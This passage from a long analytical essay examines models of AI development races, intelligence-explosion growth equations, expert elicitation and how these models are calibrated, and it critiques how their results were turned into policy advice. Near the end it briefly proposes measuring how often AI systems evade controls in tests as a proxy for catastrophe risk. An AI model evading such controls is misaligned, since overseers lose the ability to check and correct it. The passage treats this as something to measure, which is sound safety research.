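At 0.6, skipping precautions raises a team's payoff from 50 to 60 if its rival is safe, and from 0 to 30 if its rival is unsafe. This makes the race a prisoner's dilemma, in which every team has a reason to be unsafe even though all of them would earn more if they were all safe.

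In the upper part of the dilemma zone, at 0.7, an unsafe team earns only 45 against a safe one, so no team in a safe population gains by becoming unsafe. Imitation still favours the unsafe state, because a few safe teams among many unsafe ones do badly. In the model, a regulator who could get every team to switch to safety at once would need little enforcement afterwards, whereas at 0.6 teams would start cutting corners again as soon as enforcement stopped.

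Chance affects the outcome even in the compliance zone. At 0.9, a lone safe team earns less than the 99 unsafe teams around it, and by these payoffs safe teams earn more only once there are at least 19 of them. Random copying can raise their number to 19. An unsafe minority in a safe population would have to grow past 80 teams before its teams earned more than the safe ones, which is much less likely.

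Conditionally safe teams do not move either threshold in a short race. By the time such a team has seen that its rival is unsafe, it is a slow round behind, and it never catches up. More competitors do make a difference. With *N* teams in each race, safety spreads only when

*p*ᵣ > 1 − 1/(*N* × *H* × *s*)

where *H* is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*N*. With two teams this is the same as before. With five teams and *s* = 1.5, the dilemma zone extends up to 0.94, because a larger group is more likely to include at least one unsafe team, which then wins.

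In this model, "better for all" means better for the competing teams. Han and colleagues define social welfare as the teams' average payoff, and nobody outside the race has a payoff. They also tried a version in which a disaster takes away part or all of a safe rival's payoff. The thresholds for short races stayed the same, as expected, because a safe team that meets an unsafe one has already lost the prize and has almost nothing left to lose. Counting harm to the public would be a bigger change, making safety preferable at disaster probabilities below 1 − 1/*s* and so shrinking the innovation zone.

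### Long races

In a very long race, the income from each round matters more than the prize because the prize is so far away. Two safe teams then each earn *b*/2 − *c* per round, which is 1 with the paper's numbers, and two unsafe teams each earn *b*/2, or 2, if no disaster happens. The speed advantage doesn't affect these payoffs because two equally fast teams split the market evenly. Without monitoring, the teams are better off all being unsafe whenever *p*ᵣ is below 0.5.

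Conditionally safe teams do well in a long race because losing one round hardly matters. By the paper's formula, they outcompete unsafe teams when *p*ᵣ is above 0.25. Between 0.25 and 0.5, safety spreads even though the teams would earn more by taking risks. Han and colleagues conclude that some long races call for promoting risk-taking, the opposite of their advice for the dilemma zone in short races.

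This conclusion partly depends on an oddity in the preprint's payoff matrix. The preprint states that the risk of disaster rises with how often a team skips precautions. Against an unsafe rival, a conditionally safe team skips them from the second round on, yet the matrix applies the risk only to teams that are always unsafe. If conditionally safe teams ran the same risk, they would outcompete unsafe teams only when *p*ᵣ was above 0.5. Safety becomes better for everyone at that same threshold, so there would be no range in which risk-taking needs promoting.

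Excess caution can return when teams are monitored. If others detect unsafe behaviour half the time, always-safe teams outcompete unsafe ones at any disaster probability *p*ᵣ. But when *p*ᵣ is below 0.33, the teams would earn more if they were all unsafe. In that range, monitoring causes much of the excess caution, and Han and colleagues find that less monitoring would raise the teams' average payoff.

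### Sanctions, rewards and promises

A regulator following the short-race model would intervene only in the dilemma zone. Punishing unsafe teams in the innovation zone would lower the average payoff, which the group calls over-regulation. In a follow-up, *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) let safe teams give up some of their own payoff to slow down unsafe rivals or speed up safe ones. A team might punish a rival by reporting its misconduct to the authorities, or reward one by sharing staff and knowledge. The researchers found that punishment could slow down unsafe teams where useful, but could also suppress beneficial risk-taking. In several scenarios, rewards kept teams safe and sped up development without the over-regulation that punishment caused.

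In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) looked for a policy that would work in every zone. In their model, two teams can promise each other before a race to be safe, and the promise counts only if both make it. If a team breaks its promise, either its partner or an outside institution, such as the European Union, punishes it by slowing it down. A partner that punishes also loses some speed. Teams that refuse to promise can take risks without penalty.

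The group compared this with punishing all unsafe behaviour, using the same prize, race length and speed advantage as above. Without promises, punishment that slowed the rival a lot and the punisher only a little made teams act safely in much of the innovation zone, where risk-taking is preferable in the model. When punishing slowed a team as much as its rival, teams still acted unsafely in a large part of the dilemma zone.

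When teams could promise to be safe, openly unsafe teams took over at low disaster probabilities, because nobody could punish them. In the lower part of the dilemma zone, the teams that won made promises, kept them and punished teams that broke theirs. These winners were themselves unsafe towards anyone who refused to promise, so an openly unsafe team could not outrun them and take the whole prize. At higher disaster probabilities, teams that were safe without promising anything took over. The scheme worked less well when punishment was inefficient, because teams that promised safety and then broke their word could survive.

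Han and colleagues think the main advantage of promises is that the teams choose the right behaviour themselves, so the regulator doesn't need to know the disaster probability and the speed advantage in advance. A regulator would need to know both to punish unsafe behaviour only in the dilemma zone, and they accept that this is hard early in a technology's life.

Developers can do so in the model because they copy each other on the basis of average payoffs that already include the chance of disaster, as if every team had watched many races end. In a real race in which no disaster has happened yet, developers would only see that the careless teams are ahead, and copying would push them towards carelessness whatever the true risk was. The model therefore shows that promises could replace a regulator's knowledge of the risk if developers know the risk themselves. Experiments are needed to test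 whether people or AI agents copy each other in this way at all.

The same goes for who competes with whom. In the basic model, every team can compete with every other. The group dropped this assumption in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020).

### A race that happens once

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) published an older model, without imitation or rounds, in *Racing to the Precipice* at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes the model's rules and uses it to study a proposal for companies to share extreme profits from AI. Each team has a capability, which represents how fast it could build transformative AI without precautions, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. A higher safety level makes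 disaster less likely, and if disaster happens, every team gets zero.

For example, a team with a capability of 0.9 and a safety level of 0.5 scores 0.4. A rival with a capability of 0.6 can beat it by choosing any safety level below 0.2. The stronger team can respond by lowering its own safety level, and so on. Armstrong and his co-authors look for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

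*Racing to the precipice* found that extra teams and more enmity between teams can increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. Less obviously, it found that the danger also grows when teams know more about each other. The evolutionary model cannot test this because it has no variable for what teams know about their rivals' capabilities. *Racing to the precipice* models a race that happens only once, so it cannot show how short races differ from long ones.

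In both models, more competitors make a race more dangerous. This agreement is useful because teams make decisions by calculation in one model and by imitation in the other, so the result does not depend on which method they use. But both models assume that precautions slow a team down and that finishing first brings a large reward, so their agreement is not evidence for either assumption.

Newer models of races between rational players disagree about whether fear of catastrophe restrains them. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), players race however large the shared catastrophe would be, because they would lose too much by coming second. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence. Choosing between the models requires judging which payoffs are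 closer to those real governments face, which can't be determined from the mathematics alone.

### What the authors claimed, and to whom

Han and colleagues begin their preprint by arguing that researchers need theoretical models because data on the AI race are hard to get, and that such models help people understand "what outcomes are possible under certain conditions". The derivation above supports this modest claim by showing that imitation can lead teams into behaviour that leaves all of them worse off, and exactly when this happens in the model.

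At the end of the preprint, they go further and call the model "directly useful for policy makers". The journal version, *To Regulate or Not*, is more careful. It recommends the model to researchers interested in regulation and policy making, and its title replaces the preprint's "the race for AI supremacy" with "an Idealised AI Race". Its abstract also warns that belief in a race can make it real, whether or not there was one to begin with.

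The group's later summaries are more direct. On a conference poster, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2021) wrote that the timescale of a race, besides the level of risk, "decides the regulatory action required". Two overviews of their work, *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) and *Evolutionary game theory* (2023), state that the dilemma zone "requires regulation". This is correct within the model, given its definition of welfare, but it applies to real companies only if someone has shown that those companies are in the dilemma zone.

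Han, Pereira and Lenaerts (2022) wrote an article for the general public that appeared in The Conversation and on the technology site The Next Web. They say regulators should establish how long different AI races are likely to last and regulate them accordingly. They add that, according to the simulation, the races due to end soonest will be "the most important to regulate".

One problem with this advice is that a short race is not enough to justify regulation in the model, because short races also have an innovation zone in which regulation does harm. The preprint recommends that policymakers check which zone they are in, but to do so they would need to know the speed advantage as well as the risk. Suppose the disaster probability is 0.5. If skipping precautions makes a team 1.5 times as fast, the race is in the dilemma zone and regulation helps. If it makes a team three times as fast, the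 innovation zone extends up to a disaster probability of 0.67, and the same regulation lowers the average payoff. Few regulators would accept that a 50 percent chance of disaster calls for leaving developers alone, which shows how much the advice depends on counting only the developers' payoffs.

The other problem is that "short" refers to payoffs rather than years. A race is short in the model if the prize, divided by the number of rounds, is much larger than what teams earn in each round. A twenty-year race can therefore be short if the final prize is large enough. A regulator who correctly predicted when a race would end would still not know which set of results to apply. Advice closer to the model would be conditional: if the final prize is much larger than current income, and if the risk and the speed advantage put the race in the dilemma zone, then measures that slow down unsafe developers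 can make all developers better off.

The older model has also gained authority by being cited. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which opposes the view that a country should try to build AGI first, relies on the premise that racing means giving up some safety for a competitive advantage. It cites Armstrong and his co-authors among those who have argued for this premise. But their model assumes the trade-off by subtracting safety from a team's score, so its results can't support the premise. *Against racing to AGI* is more careful with its own payoff matrices, and cautions against putting much weight on the numbers beyond the order in which they rank the options.

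## Grounding: where the equations, variables and numbers come from

The race models assume that precautions slow a developer down, and the growth equations assume that each doubling of software quality makes the next one harder by the same factor. Grounding means having reasons to believe such assumptions that are independent of the model's own output. If a growth equation produces an intelligence explosion, that result does not support the equation, even for someone who already expects an explosion, because its author could have picked the parameters to get it.

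A modeller can borrow an equation from another field, measure the variables, observe how people behave, or ask experts. Most models rely on some of each, so a model can have good grounds for one part and almost none for another.

### Equations borrowed from economics

The number of researchers in the United States grew a hundredfold over seven decades, or a little under 7 percent a year. Chan and colleagues write that once AI does all AI research, efficiency gains at the current pace would expand the automated workforce by the same factor in months or years. Their worked example starts with one doubling every 4.5 months, and at that pace a hundredfold increase would take two and a half years.

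Anyone who applies the Jones equation to such an expansion assumes that λ, the parameter for how much adding researchers helps, does not depend on how many there already are. Over seventy years, universities trained the new researchers and new fields opened for them to work in, whereas the new AI researchers would all arrive in one field and share the same chips.

An example shows how data from slow growth could mislead. Suppose a tenth of research work has to happen in sequence, while any number of researchers can share the rest. Going from one researcher to two makes progress 1.8 times as fast, so an economist would estimate λ at about 0.86. With that λ, the Jones equation predicts that a hundred researchers make progress about 53 times as fast as one. The true figure is about 9, and no number of researchers could raise it above 10.

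AI researchers might also work faster than people, which would shorten the sequential steps other than waiting for training runs. Chan and colleagues list the difficulty of doing research in parallel as one of the frictions that could prevent an explosion, but their worked example, in which λ is 1.40, leaves it out.

There is some precedent for fast growth in research effort. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites estimates that staff numbers at leading AI laboratories have more than doubled each year since late 2022. However, these estimates cover only a few years and only human staff.

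Modellers borrow numbers as well as equations. One is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how well extra work on some tasks makes up for a shortage on others. Tadepalli uses 0.61, the value in Epoch AI's *GATE*, and notes that such values draw on estimates of how easily capital replaces labour in the whole economy. Estimates for AI research itself measure how easily researchers and computing power can replace each other, and they range from not at all to easily.

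How tight the bottleneck is depends heavily on this elasticity. If AI can do half of all research tasks and the elasticity is 0.61, unlimited AI labour could multiply research output by at most 6. At 0 and 0.83, the ends of the range that Tadepalli considers, the limits are 2 and 59.

### What the variable *A* measures

The Jones equation reduces software quality and research effort to one number each. Tadepalli objects that this treats quantity as a perfect substitute for quality. It implies that enough first-year computer-science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models, and that enough copies of a weak AI system can replace a strong one.

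Tadepalli's own model separates two effects of better software. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much research a unit of computing power produces on those tasks. The model holds the stock of chips and the number of human researchers fixed.

To see why both matter, imagine a laboratory with 1,000 human researchers whose AI can do half of the research tasks. At an elasticity of 0.61, it can never do more research than about 5,900 people could, however cheap its AI becomes, because people still have to do the other half. Now suppose that AI can do nearly every task, but that the laboratory's chips can only run the equivalent of 500 researchers. The laboratory then has at most 1,500 researchers' worth of labour, and letting AI do more tasks only spreads its work more thinly. An intelligence explosion therefore requires both of these conditions:

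efficiency returns = λη/β > 1

capability returns = λμ/((1 − σ)β) > 1

Here η (eta) is the percentage rise in efficiency when *A* rises by 1 percent, μ (mu) is the percentage fall in the share of tasks that only humans can do, and σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution. The symbols λ and β mean the same as in the Jones equation.

Nobody can measure η, μ or β separately, because *A* has no natural units. If a researcher squared every value of *A*, all three would halve, and the change would make no difference to anything observable. But both returns would stay the same, and over a period of steady growth they equal ratios of growth rates that people can try to measure:

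efficiency returns = growth of efficiency / growth of research effort

capability returns = shrinkage of the human-only share / ((1 − σ) × growth of research effort)

To estimate efficiency growth, Tadepalli mainly uses the fall in the computation needed to run AI at a fixed score on a science test, combined with three estimates based on training. By this measure, efficiency grows about 2.5 times a year, while research staff grows about 2.4 times. Efficiency therefore doubles 1.07 times for each doubling of research staff, which puts the returns just above the threshold.

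Capability is harder to measure because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks showing which ones AI can do. Tadepalli therefore starts from METR's time horizons and assumes that AI can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it. Tadepalli then estimates how much work lies in tasks of each length, using the times skilled people took to complete 96 METR tasks. On this estimate, every doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 percent of the work that only humans could do before. Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of the growth in time horizons to software and the rest to computing power. Counting only the software part gives capability returns of 3.45.

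METR chose its tasks to test AI systems, and long tasks are expensive to time, so they may make up a smaller share of its collection than of real research. If so, a longer time horizon automates less research than Tadepalli estimates. But even at the bottom of the range Tadepalli allows for this, the capability returns are about 1.4 with the other inputs unchanged.

The efficiency figure is the more serious problem because its starting value is close to the threshold. The four estimates behind it range from 9 percent a year to more than threefold a year. When Tadepalli drew all the inputs at random from their ranges, both conditions held in 49 percent of draws, and efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80 percent of draws. Tadepalli warns that the 49 percent is not the probability of an explosion, and concludes that better efficiency data would be the most useful data to collect.

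The definition of efficiency also affects the answer. The 4.5-month doubling in Chan and colleagues' example refers to the computation needed for training. Tadepalli's figure implies a doubling about every nine months and mainly concerns running AI systems, since this determines how many automated researchers the chips can support. Using the training figure instead would raise the efficiency returns from 1.07 to about 2.15. Two people who accept the same theory can therefore disagree about whether to expect an explosion because one uses "software progress" to mean more efficient training and the other uses it to mean more efficient running.

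Tadepalli's model only partly answers the objection that motivated it, because it still treats better work within a single task as equivalent to more work. It would count an AI system that chose research directions better than any human as more efficient at that task, so it leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman judgement about research. It also omits the computing power that experiments need, and it never reaches full automation.

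A poor choice of measure can mislead sceptics too. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) compares spending on AI research and development with yearly gains on the MMLU benchmark. Spending rose from 52 billion dollars to a projected 250 billion, while the yearly gain fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. El Louadi takes this as evidence of diminishing returns and argues that, together with the smoothness of past progress, it refutes Good's feedback loop.

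A score on MMLU cannot exceed 100 percent. Suppose an AI system starts at 50 percent and halves its errors every year. Its scores are then 75, 87.5, about 94 and about 97, and its yearly gains fall from 25 points to about 3, even though its errors fall by the same proportion each year. GPT-4 was already close to the ceiling in 2023, so later gains had to be small regardless of research productivity.

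Diminishing returns alone would not refute the feedback loop. The 17-month example of an explosion already assumes diminishing returns, with a β of 1.01. For the sceptical argument to work, El Louadi would have to show, using a measure without a ceiling, that returns diminish fast enough to push *r* below 1.

### Whether people and AI agents imitate

In Han and colleagues' races, teams tend to copy rivals that earn more. Arne Traulsen and colleagues tested this kind of rule on people in *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games* (2010). Students played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in groups of 16, with each student at a fixed or changing place on a virtual grid. The researchers looked at when players switched between cooperating and defecting.

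Players were more likely to adopt a neighbour's choice the more that neighbour earned, roughly as the formula predicts. But players also changed their behaviour spontaneously far more often than many models assume. This is a problem for the race models, which assume these spontaneous changes, or mutations, are very rare.

Jelena Grujić and colleagues questioned even the imitation part in a 2014 comparison of three experiments on grids. They found no significant evidence that people copied their best-earning neighbour or compared earnings with a single neighbour. All three experiments fitted a different rule, in which people respond to how many neighbours cooperated last time and to what they did themselves. Both rules can produce similar behaviour when neighbours who cooperate a lot also tend to earn more or less than others, so a good fit to the imitation formula does not show that people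 imitate.

Researchers have also put AI agents into such games. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) ran 3,950 games with five commercial language models. Han, who led the work on AI races, is a co-author. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 units to a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120, a catastrophe destroys everyone's remaining units with a probability that the experimenters set. The group does best by contributing nothing when this probability is below 50 percent, and exactly 120 units in total when it is higher.

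Four of the five models contributed about 20 units, an equal share of the target, at every risk level above zero. Four also contributed when the risk was zero and contributing could only lose them money. Several models could correctly identify which strategy paid more at a given risk, yet their contributions hardly changed. In the original experiment with people, groups reached the target in half their games at 90 percent risk and in none at 10 percent.

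These results are a problem for anyone who wants to apply the race model to AI agents, since the model's conclusions depend on teams responding to the probability of disaster. The results don't test imitation, though, because no agent ever decided to copy another. Huynh and colleagues put the earnings from their games into the copying formula themselves. In a simulated population of six, the formula favoured the AI model that contributed least relative to its partners. In a population of 30, it favoured one that contributed exactly its fair share, provided the risk was at least 50 percent.

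Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) also simulated the spread of strategies. Four language models wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in response to three styles of prompt. A program then let successful strategies multiply in a population of 12. When the three types started in equal numbers, cooperative strategies took over most often in ten of the twelve combinations of model and prompt.

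In the most aggressive result, aggressive strategies from Gemini 2.5 Flash took over in 77 percent of runs. But eight of the 12 agents were aggressive at the start, so aggressive strategies would have taken over in 67 percent of runs by chance. The program also reversed a tenth of all moves at random.

Even the wording of the instructions can affect how often language models cooperate. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, found that older language models cooperated at different rates in English and Vietnamese, although the rules were the same. A payoff matrix doesn't include the language of the prompt, so it can't explain this difference on its own.

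Experiments with students and AI agents do not show how AI companies behave. The participants play many short rounds with known payoffs, whereas a few companies make large decisions that they cannot easily repeat or reverse. A company also answers to investors, regulators and its own staff. Direct evidence would have to come from dated records of how long companies tested each system before release. If companies regularly shortened their tests after a less careful rival gained customers, and had no other obvious reason to do so, the imitation rule would have some support.

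### Expert judgement and Cooke's method

When modellers have no measurements, they turn to expert elicitation, which means asking experts for estimates in a structured way. They usually ask for a range as well as a best guess. It is hard to know how much weight to give each expert, because reputation and confidence don't predict accuracy well.

Roger Cooke's proposed solution, in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), is to ask experts the questions of interest along with test questions from their field whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know. For each test question, the experts give a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile. If an expert is well calibrated, about one in 20 true answers should fall below the 5th percentile, nine between the 5th percentile and the median, nine between the median and the 95th percentile, and one above the 95th percentile.

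Cooke's calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, do at least as badly as the expert being scored. Suppose that an expert's 20 answers fall 4, 6, 6 and 4 into these four intervals. Eight of them are then outside the middle two intervals, where only two would be expected, and the score is about 0.006. A second score rewards narrow ranges, because otherwise an expert could do well by giving very wide ones. The analyst multiplies the two scores to get the expert's weight, and can give zero weight to experts whose calibration is too poor.

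Suitable test questions are hard to find for long-run AI models. Experts could forecast next year's longest time horizon or the price of computing power, and the answers would arrive soon enough to be useful. Cooke's method can use such questions to identify experts who are overconfident about AI in general, but it cannot test their knowledge of events that have no comparable case.

### Biological anchors

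Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy combines measurement with judgement. It estimated how much computation it would take, using the methods of 2020, to train AI that would transform the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Since nobody had trained such a system, Cotra looked for comparable quantities in biology.

The human brain might perform the equivalent of 10^15 calculations a second, and thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so a person's brain might perform about 10^24 calculations on the way to adulthood and expertise. At the other extreme, Cotra estimated that all animal brains together performed about 10^41 calculations over the course of evolution. Other anchors lay between these, including three that assumed a network of roughly brain-like size but made different assumptions about how much training it would need.

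Cotra then gave the lifetime anchor a weight of 5 percent, the evolution anchor 10 percent, an anchor based on the size of the human genome 10 percent, and the three neural-network anchors 65 percent together. She reserved the last 10 percent for the possibility that none of these amounts of computation would be enough. She used projections of hardware prices, software progress and spending to convert each amount into a range of dates.

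Among these inputs, hardware prices had a long record, and neuroscientists could at least argue about the brain figure from evidence. But no data linked the computation in a brain to the computation needed to train an AI system, so the weights on the anchors had to come from Cotra's judgement. The weights mattered a great deal because the lifetime and evolution anchors are 17 powers of ten apart, a difference of 34 years if the computation a developer can afford grows tenfold every two years. Cooke's method could have tested Cotra's judgement of hardware prices but not the choice of weights, because no question about which anchor to prefer had a known answer.

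### Models fitted to another group's judgements

A modeller can also choose parameters that reproduce someone else's judgements. In November 2026 the economist Li Gan did this in several papers about slowing AI down, using judgements from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its *AI 2027* scenario. In the group's worked example, getting from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything takes 18 months at full speed, with a 75 percent probability of catastrophe along the way. That probability falls to about 40 percent if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it.

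Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks whether a regulator can promise to limit both the monthly danger and the delay. The answer depends on how quickly safety research reduces the danger, and Gan points out that nobody has measured this rate. The model uses 8.3 percent a month, which comes almost entirely from the two probabilities above.

The calculation uses cumulative hazard, which adds up the danger over time and equals −ln(1 − *P*) for a probability *P*. It is 1.39 at a probability of 75 percent and 0.51 at 40 percent, so the government's regime has to reduce it by a factor of about 2.7. Gan represents the regime as a 12-month pause at the start, during which safety research continues. Doing this in 12 months means removing about 8 percent of the remaining danger each month, or 8.3 percent with a small allowance for the danger during the pause.

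The figure therefore contains no information about safety research beyond the two probabilities and the choice of a 12-month pause. If Gan had represented the regime as a six-month pause, the same probabilities would have given about 16 percent a month. Gan writes that the scenario's numbers "are not estimates".

Such a fit can still show people what their judgements imply, given the model's structure. In Gan's scenario, the regulator allows at most 30 months: the 18 months at full speed plus 12 months of delay. Even if all computing power goes to safety research, it takes 17.2 months to learn enough to bring the final AI system under the danger limit. If safety research were less than 57 percent as productive as the fit assumes, no policy in the model could bring the system under the limit within 30 months. But a regulator could not use the 57 percent as a test, because it is a fraction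 of a productivity figure that nobody has measured.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models laboratories that choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Gan assumes that racing laboratories spend half, then adjusts how strongly speed improves their chances of winning a commercial prize until the laboratories in the model choose that share. In the paper's main comparison, three racing laboratories finish in 18 months but would take 69 months under a common rule. Only the 69 months is a result, because the 18 months was an input to the model.

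The adjustment fails if the catastrophe probability at full speed is below about 11.8 percent, because no strength of competition then makes the laboratories choose the assumed share of a half. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent. A reader who prefers those figures has to change another assumption, such as the share of a half. The assumptions cannot all be right together, but the failure does not show which one is wrong.

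Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, applies similar assumptions to a pause between two rival countries. In its main example, the countries can sustain the agreement until month 18.9. If monitoring costs half as much, they can sustain it until month 31.8, and if it costs twice as much, they cannot sustain it at all. Gan solved the equations exactly to get these months, but assumed the costs and the value that each country places on winning. A table in the paper marks each number in the takeoff model as a target from the AI Futures Project, an assumption, a fitted value or an implication of the model.

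All three papers use the same worked example, so agreement between them is not independent support for its numbers. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* repeats its analysis with catastrophe probabilities of 25, 10 and 5 percent, and the required productivity of safety research stays the same because Gan lowers the danger limit in proportion to the danger. The check shows that the result does not depend on the overall level of risk, but it does not establish how fast safety research reduces that risk.

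Researchers could begin to answer that question by measuring how often AI systems evade controls in a fixed set of tests, and how much that rate falls for each month of safety work on systems of similar ability. The tests would be an imperfect stand-in for catastrophe, but they would give the model a number that does not come from the probabilities it is meant to explain.

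## Calibration: what a few years of data can and cannot fix

Gan fitted models to other people's judgements because nobody had measured the quantities involved. Where measurements exist, a modeller can fit to those instead. The usual method is to try many parameter values, calculate how far the model's output is from the data for each one, and keep the value with the smallest total distance. The search takes a computer seconds and always returns a best value, even when many others fit almost as well.

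A parameter is identifiable if the available data could in principle single out one value for it, and a model's whole structure can be identifiable in the same sense. Sometimes the equation itself makes this impossible. With human researchers, the steady growth of software in the Jones equation depends on λ and β only through their ratio, *r*. A λ of 1.40 with a β of 1.01 therefore gives the same steady growth as a λ of 0.70 with a β of 0.505, and even a century of such data would not distinguish the two pairs. In other cases the equation would allow a single value to be found, but the record is too short or too noisy to find it.

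### Three curves through the same points

Suppose that a laboratory measures some ability of its AI systems once a year and gets 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. One modeller fits an exponential curve, in which every doubling takes a year. Another fits a logistic curve, which levels off at a ceiling of 200. A third fits a hyperbolic curve, which goes to infinity in year 15. With time *t* in years, the equations are:

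exponential: *x* = 2^*t*

logistic: *x* = 200 / (1 + 199e^(−0.713*t*))

hyperbolic: *x* = (1 − *t*/15)^(−8.94)

| Year | Logistic | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 2 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 4.1 | 4 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 8.2 | 8 | 7.4 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 8 | 120 | 256 | 910 |
| 12 | 193 | 4,096 | 1.8 million |

Every curve stays within about 10 percent of the data over the five measurements. By year 12, the exponential curve is 21 times as high as the logistic one, and the hyperbolic curve is more than 400 times as high as the exponential.

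The five data points also do little to determine each equation's parameters. If the modeller refits the growth rate for each value tried, any ceiling above about 60 fits the data to within roughly 10 percent, and so does any explosion date from year 15 onwards.

How long the three modellers must wait to learn who was right depends on how accurate the measurements are. In year 6 their curves are at 53, 64 and 96, so measurements accurate to a few percent would be enough to tell the curves apart. If each measurement could be wrong by a factor of two, the modellers would have to wait until about year 8. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, was wider than a factor of two in each direction.

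Under full automation, the Jones equation gives the exponential curve when λ equals β and this hyperbolic curve when λ exceeds β by 0.11. So five years of good data could fail to show whether *r* was exactly 1 or slightly above it, even though software quality reaches infinity in finite time only if *r* is above 1.

### An epidemic close to its turning point

Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, studied this problem in a case where the outcome was known within weeks. They started with a standard epidemic model, which divides people into those who can catch a disease, those who have it, and those who have recovered or died. They added a group for people in confinement, who enter it at one rate and leave it at another. Infections eventually fall only if few enough people leave.

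A model fitted to Spain's reported COVID-19 cases up to 29 March 2020, about two weeks into the lockdown, followed the past data closely. But its 95 percent range for the following weeks ranged from cases levelling off to cases growing exponentially. Only 26 percent of the parameter combinations that fitted the data led to a peak.

Cases peaked around 18 April. That does not show that the 26 percent was wrong, because the government tightened the lockdown on 30 March, the day after the data ended, and a single outcome is weak evidence for or against a probability.

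A small difference in behaviour determines whether the epidemic eventually shrinks. At Castro and colleagues' median values for the other parameters, it does so if fewer than about 0.3 percent of confined people leave confinement each day. Their median estimate of that rate was 0.7 percent. The curve of cases bends downwards at first in either situation, so nobody could conclude from the early bend that the lockdown would work.

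Better data would not have solved the problem. Castro and colleagues generated error-free data from the model, using parameters with which the lockdown never controls the epidemic, and then fitted the model to the growth phase. The predicted outcomes still varied widely, and the epidemic came under control in 3 percent of them. Adding more days of data did not always narrow the range. Even when the model was fitted to Spanish data from three weeks after the peak, the date when confirmed cases would fall below 1,000 was uncertain by about three months.

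The paper's abstract begins with the claim that nobody can precisely forecast an epidemic's turning point and end while it is still spreading. The results are a little more favourable. Uncertainty was greatest for regions close to the threshold between control and continued growth. Some regions were so far from it that the fit gave the first lockdown almost no chance of success, which is a firm and useful forecast. For models of AI, it therefore matters how close the estimates of *r* are to 1.

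### Estimates of the returns to research

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) produced the estimates behind the 17-month example. The estimates cover computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models.

To measure research effort, they counted the papers published in each field, though Chan and colleagues describe the measure as the number of unique authors. For software quality, they had only an average growth rate per field instead of a yearly series, so they assumed steady progress. They then calculated how probable each value of *r* was, starting from deliberately vague assumptions.

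The central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, and the one for language models is the highest. Its 90 percent interval, 1.07 to 3.21, is the only one that lies entirely above 1. The intervals for the other two fields, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, include values on both sides of 1, so the data for those fields are compatible both with progress that fades after full automation and with progress that explodes.

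Even the result for language models depends on how effort is measured. Ho and Whitfill also tried a measure that combines OpenAI's staff with its computing power. They estimate that between 2022 and 2025, OpenAI's spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while software efficiency tripled each year. They give computing two thirds of the weight because it accounts for about that share of research spending. Combined effort then doubles about 1.7 times a year and software efficiency about 1.6 times, so *r* is about 0.96, compared with 1.9 under the other measure of effort.

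Both measures leave out part of the effort. Language models use residual connections, a technique that owes much to computer vision, but papers on computer vision do not count as language research. Counting OpenAI's staff and chips leaves out the academics whose work the company draws on. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than OpenAI, so including it would lower the measured growth of effort and raise *r*. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and Chan and colleagues note that counting them could raise *r*.

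The separate estimates of λ and β are less reliable. Ho and Whitfill write that the data are too limited to estimate either of them well and that a λ above 1 is unrealistic, though they hope the ratio is still reasonably accurate. With a single steady trend per field, only the ratio is identifiable, so the separate values must depend heavily on the starting assumptions. Yet the 17-month figure depends on those separate values, and the data give little reason to prefer them to a pair half as large.

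### Software progress that needs more chips

Developers were also buying far more computing power during the years these estimates cover, while the 17-month example holds the amount of computing power fixed. Chan and colleagues warn that some of the progress credited to software may have come from, or depended on, the extra computing power. If so, *r* would be lower with a fixed stock of computing power than the historical figures suggest.

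It is easy to see how this could go unnoticed. Researchers usually work out software quality as a remainder: they take the growth in capability and remove the part that computing power explains. Cunningham and colleagues compare two structures, where *C* is capability, *A* is software quality and *T* is the computing power used in training:

*C* = *A* × *T*

*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

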